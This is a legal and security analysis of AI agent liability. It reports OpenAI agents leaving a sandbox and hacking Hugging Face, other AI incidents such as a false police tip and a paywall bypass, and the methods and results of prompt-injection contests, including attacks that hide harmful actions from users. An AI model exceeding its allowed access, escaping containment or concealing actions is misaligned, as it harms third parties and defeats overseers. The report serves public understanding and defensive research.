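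On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to have a larger group of its judges rehear the case. According to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026), Amazon argued that the three-judge panel had reviewed Chesney's decision by the wrong standard and that the panel's ruling would dominate an area with few precedents. The court refused on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026), and the August ruling stands.

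On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that server evidence contradicts, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns how Perplexity's servers interact with Amazon's, because the August ruling rests on the judges' understanding of that interaction. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation by early December 2026.

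The day before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who used Muse on Amazon's store saw a message that an unauthorised agent's continued access "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use securely stored passwords without seeing them. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with customers once agents do their buying.

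### Claims that remain

Amazon's simplest contract claim is against its own customers, who accepted its conditions when they opened their accounts. Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not stop Amazon from using its terms of service to regulate access. Amazon could close a customer's account or, in theory, sue. It has little reason to sue people who buy from it, but the question raised on Goldman's blog about where the ruling leaves them is a good one. If a court treats the user as the one who enters the site, the user becomes the obvious person to blame.

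A contract claim against Perplexity is harder, because Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself agreed to the terms. Amazon could instead argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts with Amazon. In California, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity knew of those contracts and intended to cause the breach, and that the breach caused a loss. Amazon's repeated notices would help show that Perplexity knew. Amazon's losses are less obvious, because Comet's users still paid Amazon for what they bought, though it might cite its engineers' time and lost advertising revenue.

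The law of trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property, can also apply to computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a price-comparison service to stop searching eBay's auctions with a program that made up to 100,000 requests a day. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, because the emails had not damaged or slowed the company's computers. An assistant that looks at a few pages to buy a kettle is also unlikely to slow Amazon's computers, though an agent that checks every price in the store each hour might.

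### When an organisation runs its own agent

Perplexity won because somebody else was the user. An organisation that runs its own agent usually can't make that argument.

Suppose a travel agency in California runs an AI agent on its own server, and each night the agent logs in to the agency's accounts with forty hotel chains to compare prices. The agency chose the task, its computer connects to the hotels' computers, and the act's word "whoever" includes companies. The agency is therefore almost certainly the party that accesses the hotels' computers, and a dispute would depend on whether it had authorisation. The Ninth Circuit said in *Power Ventures* that breaking a site's terms of use is not by itself enough to violate the act. But if one of the chains writes to tell the agency to stop, and the agency changes its agent to get around a block, it will be in much the same position as Power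 was. The act also allows criminal charges.

The agency would be safer if its agent read only pages that anyone can see without logging in. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting data from public pages probably does not violate the act, even after the site has objected. The site may still have a claim for breach of contract.

Hiring an outside company to run the agent might not remove the risk. If the browser runs on the supplier's servers, those servers contact the hotels directly, so the supplier might also be liable. Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon directly. A customer can also be liable for access it arranges. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the act by inducing another company to access part of the website of Ryanair, an airline. The judge overturned the verdict the next year, but only because Ryanair had not proved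 $5,000 of losses.

When employees use a browser like Comet at work, they are acting for their employer, so a site could reasonably argue that the employer is the one gaining access. If a hostile page gets the browser to open a work inbox containing customers' details, the employer has the same duties to report a breach as it would after an attack like EchoLeak.

A hijacking also changes who is responsible for the access. The act covers only intentional access. If a travel agency's agent follows a hidden instruction into someone else's system, the person who wrote the instruction intended that access, and the agency did not. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent is a tool that this person used to get in, even though every request came from the agency's computer. No court has yet applied the act to an attacker who used prompt injection this way, and the agency might still face a negligence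 claim for leaving its agent so easy to hijack.

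## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: can a company blame its agent?

Amazon's hacking claim against Perplexity failed on appeal because the judges thought Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's store. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI cannot blame a user in the same way, because it had built the agents and was running them itself. But by all public accounts nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, and the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

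The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They gained administrative control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained confidential information, including credentials for its live systems. Hugging Face later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

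Other developers have had similar trouble. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Four advocacy groups filed the complaint in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

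### A lawsuit without the victim

Hugging Face could probably sue under section 502 of California's Penal Code. This is the state's computer-crime statute, but it also lets the owner of a computer claim damages from an intruder, including the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. The owner has at least three years to sue.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in a complaint dated 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

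LASST does not own the computers, so it cannot claim directly under section 502. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a plaintiff use a breach of almost any other law as the unlawful practice. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for viruses and similar code.

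To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff put aside dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could answer that briefings on dangerous technology are part of LASST's normal work. If a judge agreed, the case would end without a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

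LASST doesn't ask for damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under this law. It mainly wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If OpenAI broke the injunction, it could be in contempt of court, even though the order may seem only to repeat existing law. The word "knowingly" would cause the same difficulty in the injunction as it does in the statute.

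OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's own lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in the same court as LASST. The state does not have to show that it lost money, and its complaint is much broader than LASST's.

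OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. In one case, agents got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents.

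California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring people its safeguards were strong while it broke its own policies and continued testing with protections it had reason to think were too weak (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). People at OpenAI wrote those assurances, so this claim doesn't depend on who chose to attack Hugging Face. It may be easier to prove than the state's other claims if the state can identify particular statements that were likely to mislead.

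The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court applied public nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. Under that reasoning, Bonta would need to show that OpenAI knew of the hazard, but not that it knew about a particular attack.

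OpenAI could reply that breaking into one company's servers doesn't interfere with the public, and Bonta would then point to the other incidents. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law this far, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid maker.

The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, repayment of money and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but they could be much higher if a court counted every misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each communication.

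OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. By early December 2026, no court appears to have issued any ruling in either the LASST case or the state's.

### The defence that California abolished

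At a press conference about the lawsuit, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California law has barred that defense since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

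The section does not make the defendant liable. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, and the section expressly allows the defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't cause all of Hugging Face's later spending, because some of it went on security improvements the company would have needed anyway. It could also argue that others were partly at fault, because some of the Hugging Face credentials its agents used had already leaked. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, so if a jury put 20 percent of the fault on Hugging Face, Hugging Face would recover a fifth less in damages.

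Foreseeability is harder to separate from the forbidden defence. A company may argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do what it did, even though it may not argue that the agent did it by itself. It would often support either argument with the same evidence, showing that its staff gave sensible instructions and that the agent departed from them. Judges will have to decide how much of that evidence a jury may hear and for what purpose, and no appeals court appears to have done so yet.

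LASST also has a problem with the section's wording, which refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST's own loss is the staff time it chose to spend afterwards. OpenAI could argue that the section has little to do with that kind of loss.

The section probably matters less than it seems, because the defence was already weak. If an agent is a tool, the company is liable for using it carelessly. If an agent is more like an employee, its independence helps the company even less, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot said, and failed.

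A company may be better off if a court treats its agent as a tool rather than an employee. Someone harmed by an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless. Courts have not generally extended that rule to software, so someone harmed by an agent usually has to show that a person at the company did something wrong or failed to do something they should have done. Section 1714.46 leaves that burden in place.

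### Knowing about a break-in that nobody chose

Section 502 of California's Penal Code punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Causing access describes OpenAI's role well, because it started the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems. It is harder to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The code defines this as knowing the relevant facts, even if the defendant doesn't know the act is illegal. Those facts presumably include that the access is happening, and OpenAI says it found out afterwards.

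LASST might reply that the agents left a record of their own knowledge. It cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning.

If employees had written those words, a court would normally treat their employer as knowing what they knew. But that rule applies to people who act for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user and says it can't legally be an agent. Section 1714.46 removes a defence but doesn't make a model's text count as its owner's knowledge.

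LASST could look instead at what OpenAI's staff knew. Singapore's highest court took this approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, two automated trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. One question in the case was whether one trader had known that the other was making a mistake. No person knew about the deals when they happened, so the court examined what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. But it stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning it would always do the same thing in the same circumstances. A language model isn't predictable in that way, and you can infer much less about what it will do from its engineers' intentions.

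The dates LASST gives are more damaging to OpenAI. It alleges that agents first reached the internet in May, that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and that the attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. LASST would have a serious argument if the staff who restarted the tests knew that agents were still getting into outsiders' computers, but if the staff believed they had fixed the problem, they were at most careless.

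Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Poor monitoring alone would not meet that test. Based on what is public so far, OpenAI seems to have the better argument about section 502, although internal messages could change that.

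The federal hacking law is at least as hard to apply, because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee around the end of September that neither civil nor criminal hacking law is well suited to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. A company can be responsible for an agent in that general sense and still lack the state of mind a particular statute requires.

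### Negligence and the next incident

A negligence claim avoids this difficulty because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant knew about the attack. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable kind of loss as a result. Neither LASST nor the state has brought a negligence claim for damages, but much of the state's complaint would support one.

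The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it had tested the agents without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. They said OpenAI had also not confirmed that the test environment was isolated.

Removing the filters is easy to defend, because a test in which the model refuses every task would show little about how well it can hack. But without filters, the developer depends much more on isolation and monitoring. A company that learned of a break-in from the victim would have a hard time persuading a jury that it was monitoring hundreds of hacking agents with reasonable care.

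Harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the precise event, as long as harm of the same general kind was predictable. This would weaken any argument OpenAI could make that the attack was new. California courts often look for earlier, similar incidents. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman sued a shopping centre for not hiring guards after a stranger raped her at the shop where she worked. The state's highest court ruled against her because the centre had no notice of similar crimes there. It reasoned that the more burdensome a precaution is, the more foreseeable the harm must be before the law requires that precaution.

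Bonta's lawyers argue that the Hugging Face attack was predictable. According to Smalley, they say OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years and, in the weeks before the attack, had ignored obvious signs that its agents had left the sandbox. Stanciuc adds that the complaint lists earlier cases, including one at RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and one at the Wikimedia Foundation.

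The figure of 80 incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because incidents after the July attack can't show that it was foreseeable. The state would need to prove how many came before the attack and which of those OpenAI had noticed at the time. All 80 are evidence that an attack happening now was foreseeable. A developer that loses control of a hacking agent in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, since OpenAI has published a technical report explaining how it happened in 2026.

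OpenAI's reply that every major lab has this problem suggests that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also be used against OpenAI, because it suggests that the whole industry knew of the danger. Following common practice is useful evidence of care but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court said that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

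A negligence claim would help Hugging Face more than it would help the businesses that rely on it. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak forced thousands of residents to leave the area. The court's reason was that the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. A start-up that lost a week's sales because a break-in shut down a hosting service would face the same objection.

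### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act without proving that anyone knew of an attack or intended it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

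On 25 September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what should be done about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest statement so far from a Trump administration official on liability for agents. Ferguson argued that describing agents as if they were people helps companies escape blame, and said it was too early for new laws. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that earlier that month he also questioned whether AI companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law.

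Ferguson's comparison fits a company that tells its agent to write fake reviews. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI's agents did something other than what they were told to do. A better comparison would be a machine that breaks loose from its mountings, where liability depends on who bolted it down and how carefully. That question falls under negligence, or under the FTC's unfairness test.

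The speech was a notable change for Ferguson, though it is compatible with his earlier position on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr in 2024, and the agency cancelled its order in 2025 after he became chairman. He thought it wrong to punish Rytr for what its customers might do with a general-purpose tool, whereas OpenAI's agents were already doing harm while OpenAI ran them.

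The FTC has since opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. But it can obtain an order that controls a company's conduct for up to 20 years, and impose fines if the company breaks it.

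Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need permanent logs of who authorised each task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. That is sensible advice, but it goes well beyond what Ferguson said, and a conference remark is not binding. Logs can also hurt the company that keeps them, for example by showing that an agent had tried the same thing three times before and nobody had looked into it.

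### A company that bought its agent

For an ordinary company that bought an assistant for its accounts department, PocketOS's experience is a more relevant warning than the Hugging Face attack. That attack involved experimental models in a test of hacking agents with the safeguards removed, which very few companies run. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, applies Ferguson's remarks to the PocketOS case and argues that responsibility will fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. A company that deploys a bought agent has usually granted its authority and designed at least part of its instructions.

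Suppose a building-supplies dealer in Fresno uses an agent it bought to collect prices from wholesalers each night. One wholesaler's site requires a login. The agent finds an old password in a shared folder, left by an employee who used to work for that wholesaler, and uses it to log in to the wholesaler's stock system. While looking for prices, the agent overwrites part of the database, and the wholesaler spends $80,000 repairing it.

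Section 1714.46 covers the dealer because it "used" the agent, so the dealer can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. Neither can the developer. A claim against the dealer under section 502 would still probably fail, since nobody at the dealer knew that the agent had logged in. That would change if the wholesaler complained on Tuesday morning and the dealer let the agent run again that night with the same password, because someone at the dealer would then know what the agent was doing and that it had no permission.

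The wholesaler's better claim is negligence. Its lawyer would ask why an agent that only needed public prices could open the shared folder, why a former employee's password was still there, and whether anyone had read the developer's warnings. The dealer would answer that it had followed the developer's setup guide and that small businesses can't be expected to know how agents behave at a login page. That answer might have satisfied a jury in 2025, but it becomes less convincing as accidents like the one at PocketOS get more publicity. It was never a convincing excuse for leaving the old password in the folder, which was dangerous with or without an agent.

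The section also lets the dealer blame the developer. Suppose a jury finds both negligent and puts 70 percent of the fault on the developer. For financial losses, California law lets the wholesaler collect the whole $80,000 from either one. The wholesaler will probably choose the dealer, whose name is in its logs. The dealer can then seek $56,000 from the developer, but if their contract caps all such claims at the $6,000 the dealer paid in fees last year, the dealer will still pay $74,000.

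## A public contest to hijack agents: how often attacks succeed

How careful a company should be with its agents depends partly on how likely an attack is to succeed. The incidents so far are a poor guide to this, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom mention how many failed. Contests that pay members of the public to make agents misbehave provide better figures because they also count the failures.

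### The 2025 contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to hijack AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model was which.

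The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each of which gave an agent simulated tools and a rule to follow. An attempt succeeded if the contestant got the agent to break the rule. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up any of 100 patients but had to keep each patient's records from the others. In another, contestants had to talk a sales agent into selling insulin at $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35. An AI system judged each submission first, and government experts could review appeals.

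The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, about 3.4 percent, succeeded. They succeeded against every model in every scenario. Zou and colleagues give a higher average, 12.7 percent, because they divided the successes by the number of sessions, and one session could include several attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 27.1 percent for indirect injections and 5.7 percent for direct ones. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, it was 36.8 percent for indirect injections and 4.2 percent for direct ones.

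Some of these successes were closer to jailbreaking than to strangers hijacking a company's agent, because contestants could also win by getting an agent to write malicious code or a scam.

The paper's most alarming figure, a success rate of nearly 100 percent, comes from a later test. The researchers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, and ten per scenario succeeded against most models in nearly all scenarios. The average contestant succeeded far less often, but a criminal who can copy an attack that already works has better odds.

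Attackers can often reuse an attack on other models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on the less resistant ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, succeeded in 58 percent of scenarios against agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent against those running Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more resistant.

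### A second contest, in which the attack had to stay hidden

Gray Swan's next contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded.

This time an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a reply with no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The contestant controlled a fake marketing email in the inbox and had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored how well the reply hid it.

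Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5 percent of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5 percent. Contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and against Gemini in all 37. The models took the harmful action more often than this, because an attack succeeded only if the model's reply also passed a concealment check. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and roughly half of those replies passed the check. Fewer than a quarter of Opus's replies passed, which implies that Opus took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts. A user who read the replies that failed might have noticed something wrong, though often too late to undo it.

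Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open model, worked on Opus. One contestant had written 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

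The reruns also showed how much depends on chance. Many attacks failed the second time against the same model they had beaten before.

### Where current models stand

The models in both contests are now out of date. Gray Swan has kept repeating the second contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). System cards, in which developers publish their tests of a new model, include more recent results for individual models.

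Anthropic now uses a test of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that this test replaced the one based on the 2025 contest because Claude models had achieved nearly perfect scores. On the new test, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.5 percent of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.2 and 2.0 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's software.

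Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

Newer models have not always been more resistant to attacks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a complaint from outside researchers that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers found similar declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

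How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the kind of agent as on the model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A company choosing a model for a browser agent would therefore learn little from the coding result.

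### Why the figures differ so much

Other tests from 2026 give much higher rates. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 93.9 percent against four widely used agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. Their attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tools' results, and could adjust the attack over several turns. A stranger who sends one email has much less control. The 93.9 percent and 2.0 percent rates could both be accurate, because they measure different things.

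The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are scored. In *INFUSE* (2026), the rate was 19.6 percent when a language model scored the attacks and 15.4 percent under fixed rules.

The reported success rate also depends on how successes are counted. If one attack in ten works on a scenario, a researcher can report a success rate of 10 percent or count the scenario as broken. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports both. Some kinds of attack had up to 15 attempts per scenario, while another had only three. Because more attempts give more chances to break a scenario, the paper also compares the kinds using equal numbers of attempts.

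An average success rate can also hide a weak spot. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that produce compliance documents and reports an average success rate of 10.7 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of attack succeeded between 0 and 5 percent of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded far more often.

The similar overall attack success rates in Gray Swan's two contests, 3.4 and 3.2 percent, don't show that agents failed to improve, because the second contest had different models and scenarios, left out direct attacks and required concealment.

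### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate gives less protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 100, the chance that all the attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

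This formula can be checked against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from an earlier Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. The table also includes the figures above for Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen without extra safeguards, and for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
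|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the chance of success every time, because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, so attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, its average failure rate is 1 percent. An attacker who picks a scenario at random and attacks it 100 times then has a 1 percent chance of success, while the formula predicts 63 percent.

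A real attacker can do better than this because he doesn't have to pick scenarios at random. If he knows which one is weak, he needs only one attempt. He can also learn from his failures, which raises *p*. In the second contest, successes against several models came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be when contestants found a good method and reused it. The formula can therefore underestimate a patient attacker, even though it overestimates the results of most tests.

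Attempts on different victims are also linked, since many companies use the same few models. Suppose a stranger sends the same email to 1,000 companies that use the same agent, and such emails succeed 1 percent of the time on average. If the outcomes were independent, almost every email would hijack about ten agents. If they depended mainly on the wording, most emails would hijack none and an occasional one would hijack hundreds. The average is the same, but the second pattern is much worse for an insurer that covers many of those companies.

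### Whether the tests predict harm

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Their contestants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed. An outside attacker would have to guess most of this. The contest also left out the filters and permission checks that companies put around their models.

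But real attacks could succeed more often than those in the tests, for several reasons. The contest didn't allow attacks that build up over several messages. Simulated tools can also hide weaknesses that real systems have, as Isbarov and colleagues found on GitHub. A fixed list of attacks contains nothing written for the newest model, and defences that do well against such lists often fail once attackers adapt to those defences.

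A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of this awareness affecting a choice in 43 percent of its behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. The audits were not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. The finding is still a reason for caution about very low attack success rates.

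The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for indirect injections against agents. This contest should come closer to real conditions because the agents have the same surrounding software that customers use.

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only part of the risk, because the harm also depends on how many people attack an agent and what it can reach. An agent that fails 2 percent of the time but can only read a product catalogue is much safer than one that fails 0.2 percent of the time and can send payments. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of test results with actual losses, so for now the rates are more useful for choosing between models tested in the same way than for estimating losses.

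Attack success rates could still matter in court. A developer that published one could say it had warned its customers. A deployer that had read it would find it hard to argue that a hijacking was unforeseeable, though it could point out that it chose the most resistant model available. No court appears to have considered such a figure yet.

### What criminals were doing in 2026

Criminals have begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. In a July report, the security company Proofpoint described services for making malicious emails and PDF files, advertised from about $150 a month (summarised in Underhill, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). Other tools used calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find spreadsheets and send them out. Several of the methods were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established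 that criminals were using them widely.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google researchers searched for injections on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. They looked for known patterns of wording, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Much of what they found was not criminal. Google describes an invisible instruction that tells AI assistants to change their tone, apparently as a prank, and instructions from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context. Other injections were meant to keep agents away or to improve a site's search ranking, and some were malicious. *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security group Unit 42, also reports injections on live websites.

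None of this shows that anyone lost money or data. The unauthorised Cline release is still one of the cases closest to a confirmed attack with real victims, though the assistant's role in it is unproven.

### Why there are so few confirmed losses

Criminals may rarely use the method because they have easier ones, such as the ordinary malicious code in the Nx attack. An injection has to suit the agent that reads it, and its author can't be sure that it will work twice. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the customers have made money.

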